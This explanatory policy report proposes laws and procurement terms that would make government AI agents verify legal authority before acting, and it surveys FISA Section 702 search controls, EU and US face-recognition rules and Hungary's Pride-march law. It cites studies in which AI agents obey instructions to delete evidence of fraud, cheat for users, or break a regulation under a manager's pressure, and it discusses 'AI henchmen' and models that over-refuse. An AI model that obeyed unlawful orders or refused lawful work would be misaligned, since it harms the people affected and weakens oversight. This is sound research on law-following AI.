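# Laws and procurement rules that would make government AI check legal authority before acting

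## What an authorization check is and why government AI might need one

Many acts of government are lawful only if something else has happened first. Police normally need a warrant from a judge to search a house. The Treasury can pay a bill only out of money that Congress has appropriated. A pilot on a planned strike needs approval from a commander who has the power to give it. The warrant, the appropriation and the approval are legal preconditions, which the law requires before an official act. An authorization check is the step in which a person or a system confirms, before acting, that the precondition has been met.

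Officials routinely make such checks, but governments are preparing to hand official work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) describes AI investigators that apply for a search warrant, collect digital evidence under it (perhaps by hacking into the suspect's devices) and pass the results to AI prosecutors, which draft the complaint for human lawyers to approve. In this process, the search could happen without any person looking at the warrant after the judge signs it. An authorization mandate would address this by requiring government AI to make the check. The mandate can be a statute, a funding condition or a contract term.

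### Three questions inside one check

If a police department's AI agent were about to copy a suspect's email account, an authorization check could cover three questions: whether a judge signed a warrant, whether the warrant covers this act, and whether the warrant itself is lawful. A warrant for the suspect's laptop may not cover the email account that the laptop is logged in to. Judges also sometimes sign warrants that rest on too little evidence or describe the things to be seized too loosely. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which governs searches, forbids both.

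Payments and military strikes raise the same questions. Congress appropriates money for stated purposes and usually for a stated period, so an existing appropriation may not cover a particular payment. Carrying out a strike can be a crime even when the order is genuine and names the exact target in view.

Whether an authorization exists can largely be checked against records, and the danger is forgery. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law-review article, argues that AI agents should be designed to refuse to break a core set of laws even when instructed to. It gives the hypothetical example of a prison warden who fabricates a physician's note. Because of the note, the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's daily medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. A pharmacy system that compared the note with the physician's own records would have caught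 the forgery.

Checking whether an authorization covers an act takes more work than checking that it exists, because someone has to compare its terms with the facts. Checking whether it is lawful takes legal judgment and can't be done by looking something up in a database. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Trump v. United States* (2024), imagined a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. That order would exist and would cover the act, so only someone who asked whether it was lawful would have a reason to stop.

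An authorization check also depends on whose interpretation of the law it uses. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that executive branch agencies generally treat as binding. If an AI system accepted every one of these opinions, the president's lawyers could make any action pass the check by writing that it was lawful. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists as an open problem whether the office needs reform to prevent biased opinions from clearing harmful uses of AI.

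### Where the check can sit

Today a human official nearly always does the check, such as the officer who reads the warrant before knocking or the finance officer who certifies the payment. A person can in principle answer all three questions, but someone who has to approve thousands of machine actions a day is unlikely to read many of them carefully.

An external gate is software outside the AI model that blocks an action until it has confirmed the required authorization. For example, a payment system might release no money without a valid appropriation code. Clever wording in a prompt does not affect the gate, because the gate does not process the prompt. But the gate can check only what someone has recorded, so it is good at checking whether an authorization exists, uneven at checking whether it covers the action, and nearly useless for judging lawfulness.

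The check can also sit inside the model as a trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline actions the model judges unlawful. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks for something close to this. It directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Because a model can read a warrant and reason about an order, it can consider whether an authorization covers an action and whether the action is lawful, which a gate cannot do. Trained refusal is weak at establishing whether the authorization exists. Anthropic concedes that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves, and a forged approval looks much like a real one inside a conversation.

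An AI model that has been told about a legal rule may still break it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. A note from the legal department cited a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, and the vendors certified under it cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the note stated the rule as a flat requirement and the models faced no other pressure to break it, ten of the twelve complied every time. But across the main set of combinations of wording and penalty, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

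Pressure from inside the company caused most of the drop in compliance. When the prompt included a manager's blanket permission to choose any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. A deadline had a larger effect. When the rule was softly worded and the fine was small and unlikely, the deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or below. A standing instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model. The models had seldom overlooked the regulation, which they mentioned in their stated reasoning in 96% of the violations.

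The manager result bears most directly on authorization, because a manager has no power to waive a state regulation, yet many models acted as if any permission from above were enough. The experiment is a limited guide to government. It concerned toner cartridges, ten of the twelve models were open-weight (anyone can download and modify them), and the wording used to test pressure from managers mentioned the regulation without spelling out a command. Still, an official who wants to skip a warrant would apply the same pressures, rank and urgency. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that instructions in a prompt are not enough, and they recommend monitoring every transaction and sending rushed requests to human reviewers. A sensible approach for government would combine the places where authority is checked, with a gate confirming that an authorization exists and a model or a person reading it to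 judge the rest.

### The argument from obedient subordinates

The main argument for requiring authorization checks starts from the fact that a president acts through other people, who can refuse. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list the reasons they might. The law protects employees from being punished at work for refusing to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they comply, and they have their own moral and political commitments. Subordinates can also disclose what they know, as insiders did with the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan quote, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials."

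AI agents trained only to be loyal, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", could replace these subordinates. A henchman breaks the law whenever doing so would, on balance, benefit its principal, the person it works for. It obeys the law only to protect the principal's interests, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. It has no career to lose and cannot go to prison, and its makers will have built it to keep government secrets. In one of O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's examples, henchmen at the tax agency could pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

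Lawsuits after the event would not solve this problem. Immunity rules already protect much government wrongdoing from lawsuits, and replacing an official with a machine can extend that protection. In the prison example, the prisoner can sue a human warden under the federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent running the prison deceives the staff in the same way, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the statute allows suits only against a "person". Agents also work fast, so the harm may be complete before a judge can order anyone to stop.

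All this assumes that machines are more obedient than people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small sums of money. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, with higher reports earning more. A second experiment used a tax declaration in which cheating took money from the Red Cross. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

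Newer models differ widely in whether they obey illegal instructions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put agents in a company that told them to delete messages showing fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 always obeyed, and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro did so in eight and nine runs out of ten, respectively. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Developers therefore choose whether their models obey such instructions, and customers can choose among those models. A government that wanted AI to carry out illegal orders could buy a model that does not refuse, and this possibility is the main argument for a legal mandate.

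### What can be said against it

Human officials break the law too. Soldiers did the killing at My Lai and guards committed the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and others exposed them afterwards. Famous scandals like these are rather poor evidence that people check legality before acting. A more modest argument still holds. A leader who plans something unlawful cannot know in advance which subordinate will refuse or go to the press, and a fleet of identical, obedient agents removes that uncertainty.

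A more political objection is that voters elect leaders to carry out a programme, so officials who delay lawful orders thwart the voters as well as the leader. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter grant that making a president better able to carry out a policy agenda would have significant benefits, and that people can reasonably disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is healthy. An authorization check answers this objection better than a general licence to refuse, because it stops an act when the warrant or appropriation is missing and otherwise lets the machine proceed, however unwelcome the policy. The advantage is smaller when the check must judge whether an order is lawful, because a refusal then puts the machine's reading of the law ahead of that of the officials whose job is to interpret it.

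Government AI can also fail by refusing wrongly, as when someone never receives a benefit payment they are owed. Anthropic warns that overcautious refusal has serious downsides. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, which suggests that a model can follow a rule that does not deserve obedience. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes discussions at a Cambridge workshop, where participants also worried about scale. Somebody has to decide in advance whether an agent reads statutes by their words or by their purpose, and every copy then applies that choice. Rules that officials rarely enforce could also suddenly be applied everywhere.

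Some critics object to any comparison with human conscience. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* comment on Anthropic's document, describes conscientious objection as a framework that society reserves for people with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. This is a fair objection to some of the rhetoric about trained refusal, but it does little to weaken the case for authorization checks, because an AI system can check for a judge's signature without having a conscience.

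A government could avoid all these difficulties by keeping AI agents out of coercive work. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule this out, but they expect that it would deprive the public of efficient services and that governments would abandon it once rival states adopted their own agents.

### Four ways to make the check compulsory

Lawmakers and officials can require a check through four main instruments. At the U.S. federal level, these instruments differ in who can create them and who can remove them.

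| Instrument | Who can make it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by overriding a veto | Congress, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
| Condition on funding | Congress, usually in the act that grants the money | Congress, by repealing the condition or leaving it out of the next funding act |
| Executive policy | The president, the White House budget office or an agency head | The same office or a successor, without Congress |
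| Contract term | An agency and a vendor together | Both by agreement; the agency alone, by ending the contract |

The right-hand column matters because a mandate would restrain the executive branch. An executive policy lasts only as long as the president allows it. A contract term binds a single vendor, and the agency can usually end the contract. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan favour a condition on funding partly because agencies cannot buy or run AI agents without money from Congress. The table leaves out a developer's published principles because the company can rewrite them at any time.

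Drafters will find few existing rules to copy, whichever instrument they choose. The rules on surveillance, police face recognition, public spending and the use of force mostly bind officials, not machines. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that the law places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so at present it has no law to obey or break. They propose that legislatures create a new category of "legal actors" that bear duties without necessarily holding rights. A more conservative drafter could leave the duty on officials and forbid them to deploy an agent that acts without checking its legal authority.

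## Court approval and search rules in US foreign intelligence surveillance

Surveillance law is one of the few fields where part of an authorization check already runs inside a computer system. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs how US agencies gather communications for intelligence purposes and created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to rule on their requests. Title I of the act requires a judge to approve each target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, instead has a judge approve a set of rules once a year and lets agency staff pick the targets. Staff at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search the resulting data for Americans' messages after they write down a reason and a supervisor or lawyer agrees. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but its rules still govern surveillance that the court approved before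 then.

### One order for each target

Suppose the FBI wants to tap the phone of someone in Chicago whom it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a federal officer drafts an application, which the Attorney General must approve before it goes to the court. The officer names or describes the target and swears to the facts behind the belief that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and is using the phone or is about to. The officer also describes the information sought, how long the tap will last and how the agency will limit what it gathers about Americans.

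A judge reviews the application without hearing from the target and must find probable cause for both beliefs to approve it. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a special court of review. The Attorney General can authorize surveillance without court approval on certain lines that only foreign powers use. In an emergency, the Attorney General can also authorize surveillance first and apply to the court afterwards.

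The judge depends heavily on what officials put in the application. In remarks reported by Law360, Judge James Boasberg said of approving routine applications, "I'm not writing an opinion explaining, yes, there's probable cause." Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, reports that the FBI did not follow its own procedures for substantiating the sworn facts when it sought to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and that the Justice Department later found the same failing across the bureau's applications. An AI agent given one of those orders would have found a real judge's signature and terms that fitted the target, and would have needed the evidence file behind the application to discover the defect.

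### A year's rules instead of individual orders

Section 702 covers foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify which subjects they want to collect intelligence about, such as terrorism or foreign governments, and submit written procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the data. The court can approve the certification and procedures for up to a year or order changes. Agencies can then compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.

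According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), no judge sees the individual targets, of which there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) who wants to target an email address writes down why its user probably has intelligence on an approved subject, and Justice Department lawyers review the decision later.

The yearly review can still force changes to search rules. In February 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected the search procedures for a new programme on drug trafficking. Under FISA, information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to counter a threat, whereas information about a foreigner need only relate to one. The court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the procedures neither stated the stricter test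 for Americans nor told staff how to apply it. The court approved an amended version in April. A court could review the rules inside an external gate in much the same way, correcting the test before the software applied it thousands of times.

### Searching for Americans

When a foreign target writes to someone in the United States, the government also collects that message under Section 702. The FBI receives data from about 3% of targets, but it can search that data using an American's name, phone number or email address. The agencies define a query as using one or more terms to retrieve unprocessed Section 702 information, whether the content of messages or data about them.

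The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the standard a query must normally meet. The person searching must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find it, and design the search to avoid pulling up other material unnecessarily.

In 2022 the court found that the FBI had run about 278,000 improper searches for Americans' data. Marquis lists three contributing causes: staff misunderstood the standard; they ran unsuitable batch searches, which put many terms through the system under a single justification; and the databases included FISA data in searches by default, so staff looking for something else could search it by accident.

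Batch searches also inflate the count of improper searches. If an analyst searches for fifty phone numbers together and two fail the standard, auditors treat all fifty searches as improper.

In summer 2021, the FBI changed its software so that ordinary searches excluded Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. It also began requiring a written reason before anyone read the messages found by a search for an American, and in September 2023 it began requiring that reason before the search itself. Congress wrote most of these changes into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, which also requires a supervisor or FBI attorney to approve every search for an American in advance, except where life is at risk. Searches concerning politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval, and political appointees may not approve any of them.

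| Year | FBI searches using Americans' identifiers | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | Opt-in default; attorney approval for batches of 100 or more terms |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Advance approval for searches on political, media and religious figures; yearly training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reason before the search; attorney approval for every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval before every search for an American; Justice Department audit of each one |
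| 2025 | 7,413 | Approval, reasons and records extended to a filter tool |

The counts from 2022 onward may not be strictly comparable with the 2021 total, because they come from official transparency reporting, run from December to November and cover search terms. The opt-in default also does not fully explain the steep fall after 2021. Searches dropped by 93% between the first and second halves of 2021, but nearly all of the first-half total came from very large batches run by one user, who was looking for potential American victims of a Russian cyber operation.

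### What the compliance rates measure

Justice Department lawyers audited the FBI's searches for Americans in the year after the 2024 act and found that 98.66% fully complied. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a rate of 98.9%. Overall rates can hide higher failure rates in individual divisions. Reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarized in 2025, found that 0.9% of searches failed the standard overall, but 11.6% failed in one division.

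The audit also covers only searches that the FBI has identified as concerning an American, and staff sometimes mislabel searches. In one quarterly report, the government counted 2,275 such searches and a further 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not concerning Americans. The approval rule doesn't apply to a search mislabeled this way, so a mistake can bypass software that relies on the user's label.

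The number of improper searches depends on how many searches the FBI runs as well as on its error rate. At the audited error rate, the 7,413 searches of 2025 would include about 100 improper ones, while the 3.4 million of 2021 would include about 45,000. An AI agent could easily return the FBI to the 2021 volume, and a compliance rate that looks excellent today would then mean tens of thousands of improper searches a year.

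The controls may also have stopped some proper searches. Justice Department officials told staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline might all discourage agents from searching. Nobody has systematically studied how much each contributes. The staff, whose report the board never voted on, thought the reforms were working but worried that agents could miss a threat.

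### Tools that searched without counting as searches

Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for FISA data had included a "participants filter". After an ordinary search, an agent could open a menu of people who had been in contact with a foreign target, pick one and read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had, so the software required no reason or approval and kept no record of each use.

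Justice Department reviewers questioned the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department concluded that each selection was a new query, because the system used the person's account as a search term. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it to show users the standard questions and log each use, and turned it back on. The legal definition of a query had been broad enough to cover the filter, but for years nobody had applied it that way.

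The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff judged the privacy risk to be minimal because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already returned. That is a fair point about the amount of data, but the filter also changes whom the search is about. An agent might have good reason to search a foreign target's mailbox but none to single out one American who wrote to it, and the query standard is meant to make the agent justify singling out the American. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, stressed that because of the missing records, both the number of searches and the rate of violations are unknown.

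A related problem involved an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers that analysts had chosen under Executive Order 12333, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The system did not confirm that each search met the Section 702 standard. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court told the government to address whether it could suspend the practice, the government replied that doing so would significantly degrade the agency's intelligence reports. It later argued that the searches complied because internal policies narrow what the NSA collects under the executive order. The system applied an approval given under one legal authority to data held under another, and any system that shares credentials across databases could make the same mistake.

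The court addressed filters again in its ruling of 17 March 2026, which renewed the programme for another year. The ruling is still secret, so accounts come from journalists and people who have read it. According to The American Prospect (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the judge had objected to tools that agencies with access to the raw data had built to help analysts process messages. *Senators* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *WIRED*, describes filters that pulled out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. If these accounts are right, other tools still bypassed the same check after the repair of one filter in 2025.

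Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee and a longtime critic of the programme, wrote to colleagues in June that the ruling describes "serious abuses", and he put the details in a classified letter (Wyden, 2026). He had written in an earlier letter that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal. The administration missed a September deadline for declassifying the opinion, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued to obtain it on 24 November.

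### Whether a judge should approve each search

An FBI supervisor or lawyer who approves a search works for the agency that wants to run it. Civil liberties groups want a judge to decide instead. They argue that the government collects these messages without a warrant because its targets are foreigners, and that it should need a warrant to search them for information about an American. Some courts have partly agreed. In 2019 a federal appeals court suggested that searching the messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from collecting them, and in February 2025 a trial judge in Brooklyn ruled that the government should have obtained a warrant for searches in a counterterrorism case.

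The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court instead asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, including its limits on searching, and does not require every search to pass its own constitutional test. Officials also have a practical objection to a probable-cause requirement. Marquis explains that agents often search early in an inquiry, before they have the evidence to meet it, and would have to gather that evidence without knowing whether the search would find anything. The intelligence agencies have also told the oversight board's staff of threats to life and infrastructure that such searches helped to avert.

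The burden of a warrant rule depends on when it requires a judge's approval. If every search term in 2025 had needed its own order, the court would have faced about 20 applications a day. Marquis suggests requiring an order only before an agent reads the results, or setting a standard lower than probable cause. Either change would reduce the burden, and under the first, searches that find nothing would not need an order.

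Congress has already tried a narrow version of that idea. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches for Americans in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. By September 2023 it had never applied for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required it. In 2024 Congress banned most searches made solely for evidence of crime. The legal duty alone produced no applications, which suggests that a warrant rule needs software that blocks access to the results until a court issues the order.

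### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act extended Section 702 for only two years. On 30 April 2026, Congress added 45 days while the parties argued over changes (The Intercept, 2026). Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the national intelligence office temporarily. The House failed to pass another short extension, and on 12 June a sunset clause repealed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702. The repeal also ended the 2024 limits on FBI searches, which Congress had placed in Title VII.

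Collection has continued because of a transition clause. Any order, authorization or directive in force at the repeal stays in force until its own expiry date, and Title VII's rules continue to apply to it. The court's March approval therefore keeps the programme running until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply with existing directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they defy an order to do so. In 2008 the court read a similar clause in an earlier surveillance law the same way.

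Once that approval expires, the government would generally have to use Title I and apply for each target separately, which is hardly feasible for about 350,000 targets. Two Senate committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would base the surveillance on presidential authority instead of the court approval that the statute had required.

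In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the Central Intelligence Agency asked Congress to restore Section 702. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives. Wyden and his allies are holding out for major reforms, and a warrant rule is among their main aims. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. More than 25 civil society groups oppose this because it would avoid a separate debate and vote. By 4 December Congress had not restored the law, and it was unclear from the latest reports whether the bill would include the renewal.

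### What a warrant-checking AI could copy

The most useful design choice is the opt-in default, under which an AI agent searching government records could start with no access to protected data and gain it only for a stated search. The system could require specific facts before the search runs, test every term in a batch separately, and send a record of each search to auditors outside the agency. Software could apply these steps to every search without the fatigue that seems to deter FBI agents. It could also block an improper search immediately, whereas the FBI's auditors find it later. Congress ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring for the FBI, but in May 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded that the bureau lacked the resources to build it within a year.

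When a search needs someone's approval, the system should get that approval directly from them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has required reports on how many times users "stated that they had received approval" from an attorney for a batch search. That wording suggests that the system accepted the user's statement as sufficient. A legal check on AI agents could require the attorney's own electronic sign-off, which an agent or a hurried official could not supply by ticking a box.

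The requirement for a written reason is harder to automate well. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any search, so a check that only confirms the field is filled in would block almost nothing. Someone still has to compare the stated facts with the evidence. The Carter Page surveillance applications showed that even statements made under oath need this comparison.

The largest gap in the search rules may be that they don't cover reading data without running a query. Justice Department auditors have heard anecdotally that some FBI staff now go through Section 702 data by hand to avoid running one. This is slow for a person, which limits the harm, but an AI agent could read an entire collection, retain information about every American in it and answer questions about them later without entering a search term. To close the gap, the rules would have to apply whenever the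 system picks out information about a particular American, however it finds it.

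## Court approval for police face recognition in Europe and the United States

Face recognition is one of the few police AI tools for which some legislatures already require a court's approval. The software converts a face into a numerical template and looks for similar templates in a database, which may hold driver's licence photos, mugshots or a short watchlist. Police can run it on live camera feeds to alert officers when a wanted person walks past, or search with a still image days after a crime. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans most live use and requires prior authorization for the rest, with a weaker rule for recorded footage. American law varies by state and city. The European and American laws make the police responsible for meeting these requirements and don't require the software to check that they have.

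### The European ban on live identification

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act generally prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces. The term means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database while a camera films them or shortly afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

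Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing them, and that law can allow all of them or only some. Without such a law, the ban is complete and a judge's order cannot lift it. Protocols to the EU treaties exempt Denmark, and to a large extent Ireland, from these policing rules.

Suppose a country has passed such a law and its police want to scan a railway station for an abducted child. The act sets out the steps in *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*. The police complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system could harm and how, and register the system in an EU database. They then send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must find, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the scan is necessary and proportionate, weighing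 the harm that could follow without it against the consequences for everyone the cameras film. Its approval must limit the period, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary, and officers may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. In an urgent case, they can start the scan first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an express and specific authorisation" for each use. This is far stricter than the yearly approval of rules under Section 702. It also suits automated checking, because software can compare an order that names a person, place and period with what the police are about to do.

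Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Article 27, which sets out what an impact assessment must contain, will not apply to these systems until December 2027.

Courts have had few chances to apply the exceptions. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, an article by the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, describes what the firm calls the first practical decision. According to the article, the deciding authority relied on Recital 35 and considered whether the place was publicly accessible. The firm calls earlier application of the exceptions "rather theoretical". One law firm's account is weak evidence of how judges will treat these requests once police make them regularly.

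### The weaker rule for recorded footage

Article 26(10) covers searches of existing material, such as last week's recordings from a shop camera. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, police making a targeted search must obtain authorization in advance or within 48 hours, "save some exceptions". They must document each use and report every year. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

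The rule is weaker than Article 5 in two ways. An administrative authority can give the approval, and that authority does not have to be independent, though its decision must be binding and open to court review. A government could therefore probably assign the job to an office close to the police.

The larger weakness is that police need no authorization for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence (myctrl.tools, *Article 26.10*). This exemption covers the most familiar use of face recognition, which is identifying an unknown person in a crime scene image. Police need authorization mainly when they already know whom they want and search footage to find out where that person has been.

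The duty is also not yet in force. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Police forces whose systems are already in service on that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a system's design changes significantly before then, in which case the new duties apply immediately. The same amendments require the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 26, which could narrow or widen the exemption for first identifications.

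### Hungary's law on banned marches

Hungary's closely watched law on police face recognition came from a government that wanted to identify protesters. On 18 March 2025 the country's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, amended three acts within 24 hours and without public debate. The amendments banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, a description aimed at Pride marches, and made it a petty offence to attend one. *Hungary*, a chronology in the EU criminal law journal eucrim, puts the maximum fine at €500.

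Hungarian police could previously use face recognition for a petty offence only if it carried a jail term. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis published by a network of digital rights groups, explains that the amendments extended its use to every petty offence, including jaywalking. A state forensic institute holds templates made from identity card, passport and driver's licence photos. Under the standard procedure, police send the institute an image, and the institute reports a match only if two experts independently reach the same conclusion. For petty offences, police can connect to the database directly, and an officer picks one of the five closest matches. Neither procedure, as EDRi describes them, includes approval by a judge.

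EDRi argues that the direct connection breaches Article 5. The act's definition of real-time use includes "limited short delays", so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Commission guidelines say a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. If officers can film a march, open a case on the spot and query the database while the marchers are still in the street, the use appears to be real-time. However, EDRi inferred from the legislation that police could work this way. It had asked the Hungarian police to confirm how they work and did not expect a satisfactory reply.

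A second argument concerns the word "criminal". Article 5 covers law enforcement, which the act defines by reference to criminal offences, and Hungary classed attending a banned assembly as a lesser, non-criminal offence. EDRi replies that European courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label in national law. It adds that organizing a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, with up to a year in prison, and that a camera used to find the organizers also records everyone else. EDRi's argument is persuasive, because otherwise a state could escape the ban by relabelling minor crimes.

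Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that legality would depend on whether the police software was real-time or retrospective. If officers waited to run the software until the crowd had gone home, Article 5 would not apply, and Article 26(10) had not yet taken effect. Even after it does, police might argue that naming an unknown marcher is a first identification and needs no approval. EU data protection law and the EU's charter of rights would still restrict the police, but they would not need a judge's approval before searching.

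No one had tested these arguments in court by the time Hungary's politics changed. ECNL, a group that supports civil society organizations, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that observers saw face recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. In September 2025, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* called for legal proceedings against Hungary. A year after the Budapest march, the group wrote that the police use of face recognition "remains unchallenged". National courts did review the bans themselves, and ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that the Supreme Court quashed one police ban on 31 May 2025.

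Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, reports that about a quarter of a million people marched in Budapest despite the threat of identification, and that the police did not intervene. Nine days after Orbán lost the April 2026 election, the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2021 child protection law, on which the assembly ban relied, broke EU law. That case did not concern face recognition. In June prosecutors dropped charges against the march organizers, according to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*.

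The face recognition rules outlasted the government that wrote them. Six organizations were still asking for their repeal on 18 June 2026, according to the weekly HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). On 13 October the new parliament removed the ban on depicting homosexuality from the child protection law, which took away the main ground for prohibiting Pride marches. Neither Robson nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports any change to the power to run face searches for petty offences.

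The episode is a discouraging test of enforcement. About six weeks after the ban took effect, a member state passed a law that arguably broke it, and voters removed the government before any regulator or court ruled on whether the law was a violation. Fines may not help much, because the AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

### Four American states and one photograph

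In the United States, state and city laws provide most of the specific rules. These laws differ most clearly in how they treat an ordinary case, such as a detective who has one clear video frame of an unknown armed robber and wants to search a government photo database for a name.

In Washington State, the detective would not need a judge's approval. The state's 2020 law requires a warrant to track a particular person through public places over time, or to identify people live or nearly live. It expressly exempts a single attempt to recognize someone. But a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must tell the defendant about the search before trial.

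Massachusetts passed a law the same year requiring a court order. A judge can issue the order without finding probable cause if specific facts give reasonable grounds to believe the information would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation, or would reduce a substantial risk of harm. Police must then send a written request to the motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. In 2022 a state commission recommended requiring a warrant instead.

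Maine's 2021 law bans most government use of face recognition but allows police to have a search run if they have probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed a serious crime. The police decide for themselves whether they have probable cause, then ask the state motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run the search. If they break the rules, a court cannot admit the result as evidence.

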